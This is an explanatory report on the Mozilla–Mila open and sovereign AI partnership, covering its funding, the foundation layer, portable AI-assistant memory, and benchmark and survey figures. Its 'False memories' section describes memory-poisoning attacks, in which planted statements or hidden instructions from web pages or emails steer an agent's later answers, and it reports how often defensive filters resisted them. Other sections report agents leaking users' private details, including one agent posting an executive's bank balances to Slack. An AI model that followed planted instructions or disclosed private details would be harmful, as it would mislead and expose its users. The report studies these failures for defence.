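# The Mozilla–Mila partnership on open source and sovereign AI

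## What Mozilla and Mila agreed in March 2026 and added in September

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, and Mila, an artificial intelligence research institute in Montréal, announced their partnership on 26 March 2026, with a first research project on the memory of AI assistants. The partnership's stated aim is to advance "open source and sovereign AI", which roughly means AI that people outside the big AI companies can run, inspect and change themselves, and that no foreign company or government can switch off. On 17 September 2026 the partners added a much larger project, a free software layer that lets an organisation run AI on machines it controls. The Canadian government declared its support for that project the same day.

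### The March announcement

Mila (2026) and Mozilla published nearly identical announcements, with statements from Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, and Mark Surman, Mozilla's president. The organisations promise to develop technologies that reduce dependence on closed AI systems and allow more transparency and shared work. They describe the deal as Mozilla's first partnership with a major AI research lab and intend it to grow over time.

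Most of the text describes aims. The one concrete item is a first project on trust and usability, "including private memory architectures for AI agents". An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task, such as searching a company's files, drafting a report from what it finds and emailing the draft to a colleague. Its memory is whatever it stores about the user and past work and reads back in later sessions.

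The announcement doesn't include a funding amount or a deadline. A Mila spokesperson told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that Mozilla was investing an initial CA$1 million in the first research project and would also provide extensive engineering help (*Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*). That amount pays a small team for about a year, which is a reasonable budget for a research prototype but a small one for software that the public is supposed to rely on.

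Pisano also told BetaKit that the memory project was meant to make it easier to switch AI providers. Many people find this hard because everything they have told their old assistant stays behind. Mila and Mozilla hope to build an open source tool that lets users take that material with them. However, the published text refers to *private* memory, while Pisano spoke of *portable* memory, which is a different requirement. A provider could encrypt a user's history so that no outsider can read it, but still refuse to export it in a form that a rival's model can use. A history that moves easily between providers has more places to leak from. The project needs both properties, but the March announcement does not explain how to achieve them together.

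Beyond memory, the partners have a broader ambition for the AI "stack", the set of layers that a working system needs, each resting on the one below. They list computing power, models, data and developer tools. Free software at each layer of the web's stack let almost anyone put up a site or start an online business, and Mila and Mozilla think the same could happen with AI. They consider much of the AI stack already open, but see gaps in the layers that determine whether a system is private and trustworthy, and whether it suits a world of many languages and cultures.

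They also hope for "middle-power cooperation", meaning joint work among countries, including Canada, that have research talent but no AI industry on the scale of the American or Chinese one. An open source project makes this easier because a laboratory in another country can join by contributing code, without a treaty or a joint company. Mila's news page lists later partnerships with the German institute DFKI, on 15 September 2026, and the French institute Inria, on 8 October. It is unclear whether either will contribute to the work with Mozilla.

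### The two organisations

Mozilla is a group of companies and projects under a non-profit parent, the Mozilla Foundation. The foundation's subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, develops Firefox. The group also includes the email program Thunderbird, an AI company (Mozilla.ai), an investment fund (Mozilla Ventures) and the Mozilla Data Collective. The partners' announcements mostly use just "Mozilla", so it is not always clear which part of the group is acting. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Mila and Mozilla launch project*, on the news site The Logic, that the September contribution comes from the foundation. A foundation can pay for software that it gives away without eventually having to find something to sell alongside it, as a company would.

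The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in 1993. He later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. Mila is now a non-profit that links the Université de Montréal, McGill University and other Québec institutions, and it describes itself as the world's largest academic centre for deep learning. It counted more than 1,500 members in March 2026. By September the partners were citing close to 2,000 "researchers and professionals", which may reflect growth or just a broader count.

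According to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*, Bengio moved from directing Mila's research to an advisory role in 2025 to concentrate on AI safety and international policy, and Hugo Larochelle, another deep learning researcher, became scientific director that September. The March announcement names Bengio as Mila's founder but quotes only Pisano from the institute.

Mila is one of three national AI institutes that the federal government funds under its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The others are the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. The government of Québec also gave Mila CA$36 million in February 2026, a month before the Mozilla deal. Mozilla's first million was small by comparison. In March, Mila mainly gained engineers from Mozilla with long practice in publishing and maintaining free software, which university institutes don't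 usually do. Professors and students write code to test an idea and tend to move on once the paper is out, but software that a hospital depends on needs fixing for years.

### What "open" and "sovereign" mean here

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

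With a *closed model*, only the maker holds them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Customers send requests over the internet to the company's servers, which compute the answers, and pay by subscription or by usage. The company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and customers have to send their data to the company's machines.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on a private computer with no connection to the maker and train it further on their own material. The maker cannot take back a downloaded copy. Businesses use these models as a starting point. In August 2026, for example, the legal information company Thomson Reuters released an internal model that it had trained on top of Qwen, an open-weight model from China (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses*).

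People disagree about whether such a model counts as *open source AI*. They agree on the general idea, which comes from software, that people should be free to use, study, change and share a system. For ordinary software, it is enough to publish the source code, the human-readable text from which a machine builds the program. A model's weights are more like the finished program. People can run and modify them, but can't tell from them what data the model learned from or how its makers prepared it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, therefore requires AI developers to also release the training code and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Some free software advocates consider this too weak because it doesn't require developers to release the data. Many companies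 ignore the OSI's definition and call their models "open source" when they have published only the weights.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the account of the data that the OSI asks for. Fully open models are rare, so Mozilla uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it says otherwise. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, mentions one example of a fully open model in his introduction to the same work. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Surman wrote in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, in August 2026, that the question of what meaningful openness requires was "still very much up for discussion".

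When the partners write "open source AI", the reader should usually assume that the model inside the system is open-weight. This matters little to a small firm that wants to keep its documents in-house, but a lot to a public body that has to explain where a model's errors come from, or a country that wants to be able to rebuild the model from scratch. Mila and Mozilla can still make the software around the model open source in the strict, traditional sense, whatever model the user puts into it.

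*Sovereign AI* is AI that a country or institution can run and govern without a foreign government or company being able to cut it off or overrule it. Canada is interested in it partly because it wants to depend less on American technology. The federal government has also been exploring a sovereign cloud, meaning data centres under Canadian control.

### Why Mozilla wanted the deal

Krikorian writes that Mozilla exists because one company tried to control the way into the web and an open community prevented it, and that the same contest is now under way over AI. Mozilla therefore wants to make AI something people can own, not only rent. It cannot do this alone, because it has no large research laboratory, and it has been gathering allies. In April 2026 The Logic described an alliance of organisations around Mozilla that wanted open AI to be as easy to use as ChatGPT or Claude. Surman told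 The Logic that the purpose was "an independent, truly open source stack for AI", and Pisano spoke of the danger of people and governments being "locked into a very small set of AI providers". Mozilla Ventures has invested in the start-ups Transformer Lab and Adaption. Mozilla.ai is an older and larger investment. The foundation set it up in 2023 with $30 million to promote trustworthy AI, and by August 2025 it was preparing its first commercial products under a new chief executive, John Dickerson, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025). It now offers, among other things, open source software that routes a company's requests among different AI providers. This overlaps somewhat with what Mila and Mozilla have since set out to build, so Mozilla will have to decide which of its organisations maintains what. Mila supplies the research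 staff that Mozilla lacks, and Pisano told The Logic in the spring that the institute had dedicated a team of researchers to the effort.

At that stage the plan was to spend some months finding out what was already freely available and where the gaps were. The September project came out of that survey.

### The September announcement

The partners presented the new project at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. They are building what they call an "open source AI foundation layer", the software between an open model and the people who use it. Mozilla says the goal is to make owning AI as easy as renting it. The layer has two parts. The first is an open standard made up of interface contracts, which are published rules for how two components of a system exchange data, so that a user can replace either component. The second is a reference implementation, a working system that follows the standard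 and that any organisation can install. Intended users include small manufacturers, whose staff could ask a private assistant about the company's manuals and past project files without that material leaving the premises.

Portable memory, the March project, is a research problem whose benefit goes to individual users, while the foundation layer added in September is mostly an engineering problem, with small businesses, hospitals, charities and governments as its customers. Both are meant to make it possible to leave a provider. In the September announcement, the partners say they spent the previous six months designing the architecture, choosing open source components for each layer and testing that the whole system worked from end to end. Their account of those months does not mention memory, and it is hard to tell from it how far the March project had got.

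The partners say they changed emphasis because good open models are no longer scarce, but the means of putting them to work are. Hemmadi also judges that the leading open models can do most of what matters to ordinary users and businesses, but are not packaged for easy use. In support, Mozilla cites its own research, which found that 79% of developers who add AI functions to their software use open models, yet only 53% of teams ever reach production, the point at which real users depend on the system. It lists cost, security, integration and maintenance as the obstacles.

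The figures fit the partners' diagnosis but do not establish it. One covers developers and the other covers teams, and many AI projects built on closed models also stall. Working out how much of the difficulty comes from using open models would require the production rate for comparable teams that use closed ones. If that rate were also near 53%, the difficulty would lie in adopting any kind of AI, and a better package for open models would remove only some of it.

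The partners' roles also changed. In March, Mila was to bring the research, and Mozilla its experience of turning research into widely used software. Under the September arrangement, Mila leads "the technical delivery and coordination of the project", and Mozilla contributes technical expertise as the industry partner. Federal policy probably explains why Mila leads, even though shipping and maintaining software is Mozilla's trade. The federal strategy *AI for All*, from June 2026, made open source AI a national priority, and the government has made Mila responsible for that part of it, much as it gave Amii a national AI literacy programme. McLauchlan (2026), in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*, reported the assignment on the day of the announcement. With a national institute available, the government was unlikely to give the lead to an organisation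 headquartered in San Francisco, even though Mozilla's president lives in Toronto.

Mozilla is putting in an initial CA$5 million. Hypertec, a Montréal company that makes and runs computing infrastructure, is adding CA$1 million in the first year. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, declared the government's support, though the amount was still under negotiation.

It is unclear whether Mozilla's CA$5 million includes the CA$1 million from March. The partners speak of "fresh investment", which suggests the money is additional, but they also call the CA$5 million the "initial" investment in this project. BetaKit and The Logic reported the announcement without explaining how the two sums relate. Mozilla's total commitment is therefore CA$5 million if the March money is included and CA$6 million if it is not.

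Hypertec's million is meant to speed up the first Canadian installations of the foundation layer on Hypertec's own hardware. The company stands to gain, since every organisation that stops renting AI and starts running it needs machines. In September 2025 Hypertec, Mila and a third company, 5C, had already announced a "Sovereign AI Research Hub" at Hypertec's campus in the LaSalle district of Montréal, with total investment of up to CA$250 million, according to Mila (2025). There is nothing improper in a supplier paying for trials on its own equipment, but these trials will not test the partners' promise that users can swap any part of the system for a better one, which should include the hardware. Testing that would require an installation by an organisation that bought its machines elsewhere and had no help from Hypertec.

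According to McLauchlan, Mozilla and Mila expect to publish working technical standards within six months, by about 17 March 2027. McLauchlan gives no date for the reference implementation, which is software that outsiders can download, install and test. A standard is a document, and a committee can publish one before anybody has built a system that follows it. The partners could therefore meet their deadline by publishing only a specification, which would leave a small business or a charity with nothing to install.

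The partners have invited companies, research institutions, funders and governments to join them. Mila's list of announcements, which ran to 10 November 2026, contains nothing about the project after 17 September.

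## Moving an assistant's memory from one model to another

Someone who has used the same AI assistant for a year has usually told it a lot about their work, their health and how they like a report laid out. They lose all of it when they change provider. Hemmadi (2026), in *Mozilla's open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech*, quotes Pisano calling this "a big cost". The March project aimed to prevent this loss.

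### What the partners have published

The first results came out in November 2026. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) presents a free set of tests for the memory systems that AI agents use. The team also built a prototype memory system, MilaMem, and a "governance layer", a filter that fits around any memory system and applies the user's rules about what to store and what to hand out. Nine of the ten authors work at Mila and one at Mozilla, which paid for the research.

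The partners have also drafted a form, the Agent Memory System Card, on which a developer states what a system stores, where the data is kept and what the user can change or delete. In *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*, Downes (2026) quotes Mozilla's reasons for the card, which are that memory "should live with you" and that people should be able to compare memory systems the way they compare cars.

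None of this moves a memory from one provider to another, so a user who wants to leave ChatGPT and keep its memory has to use other means. Goel and colleagues treat portability as a design matter that developers describe on the card and the tests do not measure. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a copy of Mila's article about the two tools, describes no transfer format and names memory shared by a team as the next subject. Eight months after the announcement, the partners have published a good deal on private memory but very little on portable memory.

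The general method is fairly clear, and MilaMem's design would suit it because MilaMem keeps a full log of what it receives, stores each input as the user wrote it, and works with any language model.

### What the memory consists of

A chatbot with a memory feature runs the same language model as one without. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, explains that the application selects summaries of earlier exchanges and adds them to the text the model reads with the new question. The memory is portable because these summaries are text kept outside the model, which a different model can also read.

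Transcripts, the word-for-word records of past conversations, are the fullest part of a memory. They are plain text and transfer completely, although each provider structures the file differently.

Many systems also store extracted facts, short statements such as "allergic to penicillin" or "prefers metric units". Mem0, a widely used memory product, uses a language model to extract them from the conversation and decide whether each one adds to, updates or replaces an older one. Facts transfer well if the user can access them.

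Summaries are longer, and often mix what the user said with what a model inferred. They also transfer as text, but the text doesn't show a new assistant that "is anxious about money" was a guess. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's report on a March workshop that the Mozilla Foundation helped organise, therefore recommends that any standard keep the user's own statements separate from a model's inferences.

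The remaining part, the embeddings, does not transfer. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model computes embeddings, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system uses them to find stored passages relevant to a question, which is called retrieval. For example, a question about dinner can bring up a note about shellfish even though the two share no words.

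Some of what a user experiences as memory isn't in any of these files. If the old model responded to "keep it short" with two sentences and the new one responds with two paragraphs, the user will notice a difference even though the preference transferred intact.

### Why the text has to be embedded again

Two embedding models can turn the same text into lists of numbers that are the same length but unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on batches of 8,192 texts. They embedded each text with two models and ranked how close the two results were, compared with all the other candidates. In 14 of 20 pairings, the correct match ranked around 4,100th, as it would by chance. The other six pairings were all among three models built on the same base network, and their raw embeddings matched almost perfectly.

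They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert one model's embeddings into another's without using any text embedded by both. On texts like those in its training data, the right match ranked first between 82% and 100% of the time. On hospital records, a kind of text the translator had not trained on, some pairs of models stayed at 100%, while one fell to 1%.

Companies with very large databases have a simpler option, since they hold the original documents and can embed a sample with both models. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a function g that maps a new-model embedding into the old model's space. Training minimizes the average of ‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖² over the sample. New questions can then search the old index. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), the method's reported search quality is 95–99% of what full re-embedding would give. The same paper concludes that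 reusing an old index only postpones the cost of a complete migration.

The user should keep the text, throw the old embeddings away and compute new ones. For one person's memory, this takes too little time to be worth postponing. A small embedding model has about 110 million parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. (A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word.) Embedding 800,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about three minutes on a laptop that performs a trillion operations a second.

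The translation work matters more for privacy. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to recover information about documents, such as an email's topic, from embeddings alone, without knowing which model made them. An index of embeddings therefore needs the same protection as the text, and a user who leaves a provider should want both deleted.

### The move, step by step

A user with 400 past conversations of 2,000 tokens each has a history of 800,000 tokens, or about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

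**Export.** The user can download the full archive from the old provider or ask the old assistant to write out everything it has stored. Asking the assistant is quicker, but the archive is the better starting point because the assistant's description may leave things out. Goel and colleagues tested how completely and accurately agents report what their memory holds on a topic, and none of the systems scored above 84%.

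In the extraction step, a language model reads the archive and writes down the facts worth keeping. If it finds 300 facts of 25 tokens each, the memory shrinks to 7,500 tokens, less than 1% of the original. This mostly removes small talk and finished business, but it also removes reasons, doubts and exact wording. For example, "I might give up meat for a while, my sister has" can become "vegetarian". Paterson (2026), in *Agent memory as a file format*, objects to distilled facts for this reason and prefers to store pages of ordinary prose.

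The user also has to choose which model reads the conversations. A model on a provider's servers has to be sent all 400 of them. A small model on the user's own computer keeps them private but will probably miss more. According to Stanford HAI, most memory systems in use rely on hosted models. Its report recommends using small local models for the sensitive work and a larger one only when the user agrees. Either way, it makes sense to keep the archive so that a better model can repeat the extraction later.

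**Each fact needs a recorded source and date**, including which conversation it came from and whether the user said it or a model inferred it. Without dates, a new assistant can't tell the user's current address from the last one. Outdated memory can be worse than no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

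**The user can hold the encryption key.** Encryption makes the memory file unreadable to anyone without the key, so privacy depends on who has it. If the file stays on the user's laptop, nobody else has a copy, but the user has to back it up and transfer it to their phone. A hosting company can do both, and if only the user has the key, the company can't read the file it stores. But if the user loses the key, the memory can't be recovered.

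Because the key is on the user's side, the search has to run there too. This is easy with one person's data. The 300 facts take up about 30 kilobytes and the full archive about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. The embeddings of the facts need nearly a megabyte, thirty times as much as the facts. Paterson's format puts everything in a single zip file of text pages, with an optional search index whose file name includes the name of the embedding model that produced it. Whether people use such a system will still depend on convenience. Stanford HAI's report lists the trouble of self-hosting as one reason earlier personal data stores, such as Solid pods, never caught on widely.

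When the user asks a question, the software retrieves the stored facts closest to it and adds them to the request. Ten facts add 250 tokens. This is the second reduction, after extraction, and what it loses depends on the question. If the software retrieves ten facts and the relevant one ranks eleventh, it is left out. Losses from the two steps compound, so if extraction kept 80% of the facts the user will need and retrieval finds 90% of those when they matter, the assistant has the right fact 72% of the time.

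A user with only 300 facts could skip this step and send all 7,500 tokens every time. At 50 requests a day, that is 375,000 tokens instead of 12,500, which is affordable with many models. But every request, even one for a pasta recipe, would then send the user's medical history to the provider.

The memory system should also enforce who may read what at retrieval. In Stanford HAI's proposed design, an assistant never gets the whole store. It sends a request, and a control layer checks what the user has allowed that assistant to see, returns the minimum the task needs, and logs the access. Goel and colleagues give good reasons for putting these checks in the memory system rather than in each agent: the information outlasts any one agent, the user may connect agents that they can't inspect, and an agent told to finish a task will use whatever helps. Some business software already keeps logs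 of this kind. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory changes in the organisation's audit records. Those records are for the employer's security staff, but in a personal system the user would need to hold them.

**Insert.** The software places the retrieved facts in front of the question and sends both to the new model. A language model can only work on readable text, so the facts are no longer encrypted at this point. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives those ten facts and may build its own memory from them, which the user's key does not protect. The only complete protection is to run the model on a machine the user controls. Otherwise, the user can switch off the new provider's memory feature and limit how much the software retrieves.

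A user who corrects or deletes a remembered fact can leave copies of it in the extracted list, a summary, the embeddings, the transcripts, a backup and the old provider's servers. If the fact is deleted only from the list, the next extraction from the archive will bring it back. MilaMem hides a deleted memory from search but keeps it in the raw log. A portable file should therefore either omit the deleted passage entirely or include a record of deletions that every later extraction must follow.

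### How much a memory system recovers

Researchers test memory by loading a long history into a system and then asking questions about it. The usual tests are LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025). Goel and colleagues reran both, along with newer tests, using the same language model throughout. They compared six set-ups: no memory, a baseline that pastes into the prompt as much recent history as fits, MilaMem, and three published systems. These were Mem0, Letta (which keeps some facts permanently in the prompt and the rest in a searchable archive) and HippoRAG 2 (which links people and things in a graph and returns the original passages).

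On LoCoMo, the baseline of pasting in the history did best, with 93.8% of answers correct, ahead of HippoRAG 2 with 89.4%. The histories are short enough for a current model to read, so LoCoMo no longer shows much about memory. On LongMemEval, which is harder, MilaMem got 73.2%, HippoRAG 2 got 71.2%, Mem0 got 71.0%, and pasting in the history got 51.0%. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) criticises LongMemEval for its narrow range of topics and somewhat unrealistic conversations.

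BEAM, a newer test, comes closest to the user with 800,000 tokens of history because it includes histories of 500,000 and a million tokens. At a million tokens, the baseline's accuracy fell to 29.9%. HippoRAG 2 answered 59.7% of questions correctly and MilaMem 57.3%, so even good systems failed on about four questions in ten.

These results also bear on the choice between extracted facts and original text. Mem0, which extracts facts, scored 44.9% at a million tokens, well below the two systems that return passages as written. This is consistent with the concern that extraction loses information. But Mem0 also gave the model far less to read, about 1,400 tokens per question against 7,600 for MilaMem and 12,100 for HippoRAG 2, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to extraction. A fair test would give every system the same number of tokens. Either way, the 250 tokens in the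 worked example are few by comparison, and a user who cares about accuracy should probably retrieve some of the original conversation along with the facts.

Storing the history takes time, though it only has to be done once per move. On LongMemEval, HippoRAG 2 took about 25 minutes per question and MilaMem took nearly ten, mostly for storage.

Evo-Memory takes a different approach, testing whether an agent learns from earlier problems in a series covering mathematics, science and the use of software tools. No memory system beat the agent without memory by more than 1.3 percentage points. These results suggest that a user who changes provider loses little besides personal context.

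These scores come from one run of one configuration per system. In most of the tests, a language model did the marking, without a check against human markers. The leading systems' scores are close enough that other settings could change their order. MilaMem is the researchers' own system, although they do not claim that it wins overall. Vendors' published scores on the same tests are not comparable with these because vendors use their own prompts and marking.

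### Private details in the wrong message

Mila's article mentions a case from Business Insider in which a technology executive had an AI agent review his bank accounts every month. With its first report, the agent posted his balances to the company's Slack. The leak involved no break-in, since the agent had legitimate access to the information.

Goel and colleagues built a test of 729 tasks for this kind of failure. In each task, the agent had to write a message using a memory filled with personal details, some suitable for that message and some not. An agent arranging a repair with a landlord, for example, needs the user's free afternoons but not the diagnosis that explains them. The table shows the results alongside the accuracy scores and the share of deletion requests that worked.

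| Set-up | LongMemEval, correct | BEAM (1M tokens), correct | Messages with a leak | Messages both helpful and leak-free | Deletions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.8% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 33.2% | – |
| Recent history in the prompt | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 29.1% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 44.9% | 68.9% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Letta | 54.6% | 45.9% | 62.3% | 23.2% | 19% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.2% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 26.8% | 0% |
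| MilaMem | 73.2% | 57.3% | 57.6% | 30.9% | 47% |
| MilaMem with a filter on recall | not run | not run | 31.8% | 46.0% | not run |

Every memory system leaked in more than half of the tasks. The agent with no memory wrote messages that were both helpful and free of leaks more often than any agent with an unfiltered memory.

The filter had a language model examine each retrieved memory and withhold anything sensitive that the task did not clearly require. It cut the share of messages that leaked information from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful messages fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. That is a good trade-off, but nearly a third of messages still leaked information. The researchers tested the filter only on MilaMem, so its effect on the other systems is unknown.

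Encryption would not have prevented any of these leaks, because each happened after the system had properly decrypted the memory. Portability may lead to more leaks, because several assistants that behave differently then use the same store. Users who move a memory may be safer leaving out the most sensitive parts.

Filtering facts before they are stored can help with that. In another test, the user gave an instruction such as "do not retain my health information". MilaMem had no way to apply the instruction on its own. With the filter, it kept at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts and wrongly dropped about the same share of the permitted ones. Importing an old archive is a natural time to apply such a rule, since the user can review what the filter rejected.

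Deletion worked badly in every system. MilaMem carried out 47 of 100 requests and Letta 19, and no system carried out more than 3.7% of requests to change a fact. The marking was strict, since the agent had to give only the new answer and also get related facts right. Some of the zero scores also reflect the test set-up, because the researchers' connection to Mem0 did not offer its function for deleting a record by number. But the researchers also cite a separate test, Bemula, in which no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests to forget. Goel and colleagues conclude that users need a screen where they can see and remove memories themselves, as well as a chat window. Storing memory in plain text files provides this with almost no extra work, because the user can open the file and delete the line.

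### False memories

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. If a false statement or hidden instruction in one of them gets into the agent's memory, it can affect answers weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

Goel and colleagues tested MilaMem against 360 such attacks of six types. With no filter, it resisted 40% of them, and its answers followed the planted memory in the rest. A filter on storage raised the share resisted to 85%, a filter on recall raised it to 82%, and the two together raised it to 89%. Even with both filters, MilaMem resisted only 68% of attacks of the most effective type. The researchers placed the false memories in the store directly, so these figures measure how much harm a planted memory does, not how often an attacker would manage to plant one.

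An import is quite similar to that experiment. The new system takes in years of material at once, including anything harmful that the old one picked up, and any defences the new provider applies to live web pages and emails will not have screened it. The note of each fact's source helps here, because "The user's bank changed its phone number" deserves more suspicion if it came from an email than if the user typed it. A format that drops the source removes the easiest way to tell which it was.

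### What providers and the law already offer

OpenAI and Anthropic let people download their conversations from ChatGPT and Claude, and Google does the same for Gemini through its Takeout service. Anthropic also lets people import memory from another assistant into Claude. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and then pastes the answer into Claude.

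A downloaded archive is complete, but a rival's assistant can't use it until somebody converts it. Copied text works immediately between almost any two assistants, but it is incomplete, usually lacks sources, and mixes statements with guesses. Copied text is probably good enough for someone who switches once and mainly wants the new assistant to know their job, family and taste in prose. They could fix most of the errors by reading and correcting a page or two of facts.

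The law helps people get their data out of an assistant, but it does not require a new provider to accept it. Under Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain the personal data they gave a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. Québec, where Mila is based, has had a similar right since September 2024. Both rights cover what the user supplied, such as messages. Québec's law expressly excludes information that the company created or inferred, and European regulators read the GDPR the same way. The profile that an assistant has built up may therefore fall outside these rights, although it is the part that users would miss most.

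Stanford HAI's report makes a similar complaint about the GDPR and California's privacy law, the CCPA. The rights in both laws point towards memory that users control, but the technology needed to exercise those rights does not yet exist at scale, and the companies best placed to build it benefit from keeping their users.

An open format would mainly help people who use several assistants at once. Copying memory by hand leaves a separate copy in each assistant, and a correction made in one doesn't reach the others. With a shared format, the user could keep one store, correct it once and give each assistant access to a different part. Stanford HAI's outline of a minimal standard includes common fields for facts and preferences, with their source, date and degree of certainty; common commands for reading, changing and deleting them; and permissions that the user can withdraw.

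Several efforts aim to make an assistant's memory portable. Thines (2026), in *Agent memory needs its OpenTelemetry moment*, counts four mutually incompatible memory formats in a programmer's typical set of tools. Thines writes for LoreKit, which sells its own product in this field, but the count is easy to check. Infantado and Leroux (2026), in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, have submitted a provider-independent design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The design is an early draft that expires on 20 January 2027 and has no official standing. AI Disclosures Project's *Interoperable agent memory* is more practical and includes a working prototype that connects to more than twelve agent systems without changes to those systems. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable Memory* is a research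 programme on standards and reference implementations for the same purpose.

Mila and Mozilla are better placed to test existing memory formats than to create another, which would add little unless large providers agreed to read it. HEAMS already operates different memory systems through the same four commands, so the researchers could load a million-token history into one system, export it, import it into another and ask the BEAM questions again. The drop in score would measure how much was lost in the move. They could then delete ten facts from the exported file and check whether the second system still returned them.

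## Building an AI system that an organisation runs itself

Mila and Mozilla want the foundation layer to close a gap between trying an open model and relying on one. As evidence of the gap, Mozilla cites two figures from *The State of Open Source AI*. The share of developers using open models (79%) is sound, but the share of teams that reach production (53%) describes a different group of people, and the same survey contains a better figure.

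### What the survey found

In May 2026, Mozilla and the developer-survey firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI functions to their applications. The results, published as *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, show that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

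SlashData gives 53% only as the bottom of a range. It split 954 professional developers by the size of their employer, and the share of open-model users in production ran from 53% to 57%. If Mozilla took its figure from there, it combined a share of all the developers in the survey with a share of professionals who already used open models, and called the professionals "teams". The word "ever" is also too strong. The survey recorded what people were running in May, so a developer who started in April counts as not having reached production. When Mozilla first announced the report in July, it used the correct figures of 51% and 63%.

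Misreporting 51% as 53% changes little. The rate for closed models matters more because it shows how much of the difficulty is specific to open ones. Among closed-model users, 37% were not in production, compared with 49% of open-model users. If open models became as easy to deploy as closed ones, about three quarters of that 49% would probably still not be in production.

Even the 12-point gap is hard to interpret, because half the developers use both open and closed models. Someone who runs a product on Claude and experiments with Qwen lowers the production rate for open models, even if they never tried to put Qwen into production. Comparing the 29% who use only open models with the 21% who use only closed ones would avoid this problem.

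The gap also depends heavily on company size. In businesses of 2 to 50 people, 54% of closed-model users were in production, about the same as for open models. In companies with more than 1,000 employees, the rate for closed models was 73%, while the rate for open models stayed below 58%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise are not the obstacle, since large companies have plenty of both and still do no better with open models. That is a good argument for shared tools, but large companies' compliance requirements may also help explain the gap. Mozilla lists ready-made security and health-privacy certifications among the remaining advantages of closed providers.

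Small businesses, which the partners mainly want to help, therefore show almost no gap. This weakens the partners' case less than it seems to, because the survey reached only organisations that have a developer. It missed those without one, such as some charities, which would need a ready-made package most.

In Mozilla's report, 27% of 1,411 developers named infrastructure costs as a difficulty, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, 23% deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Eighteen per cent named integration, which Mozilla's announcement lists among the four things that stop teams, and only 17% named the models' performance. In North America, 21% reported no major difficulty, compared with 12% worldwide.

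Developers who name a difficulty may not abandon a project because of it, so Mozilla's comparison of developers who gave up open models with those who kept them is better evidence. Both groups complained about cost and compliance about equally, but those who gave up open models named operational problems more often. The survey therefore supports the partners' view that the software around the model needs work, though it suggests that improving this software would help less than "only 53%" implies.

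### Interface contracts and the reference implementation

The partners have specified the foundation layer only in outline. They want every part to be replaceable and each organisation to choose its own models and controls, and they promise governance and access control from the start. They do not seem to have published a list of the components they have picked, and the technical standards are not due until March 2027.

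The layer's two halves, interface contracts and a working system, depend on each other. Contracts written without a working system tend to contain ambiguities that nobody notices until two teams build parts that don't fit together. If the system has no contracts, every component relies on undocumented behaviour in the others, and users are soon tied to the parts it came with.

The connection between an application and a language model shows what a contract does. Each provider has its own format for requests, so software written for one needs changes to work with another. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Open Responses, a standard common format that OpenAI modelled on its own format and donated in October.

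In OpenAI's format, the application sends a request that names the model, supplies the input, and lists any tools the model may use, with the arguments each tool takes. The server returns a list of items, each of which may be text for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a search of the parts catalogue for "M12 bolt". The application runs the search and sends back the result, labelled with the identifier of the tool request. If two model servers follow this format, a company can replace one with the other by changing an address and a model name.

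A translation library can achieve something similar without the providers' cooperation. An example program on Mozilla.ai's *Open Source Tools* page uses one called any-llm, which connects to more than 40 providers. Changing one line switches the program from an OpenAI model to a model on the user's own computer. But somebody has to update the library whenever a provider changes its format, whereas a contract moves that work to the providers.

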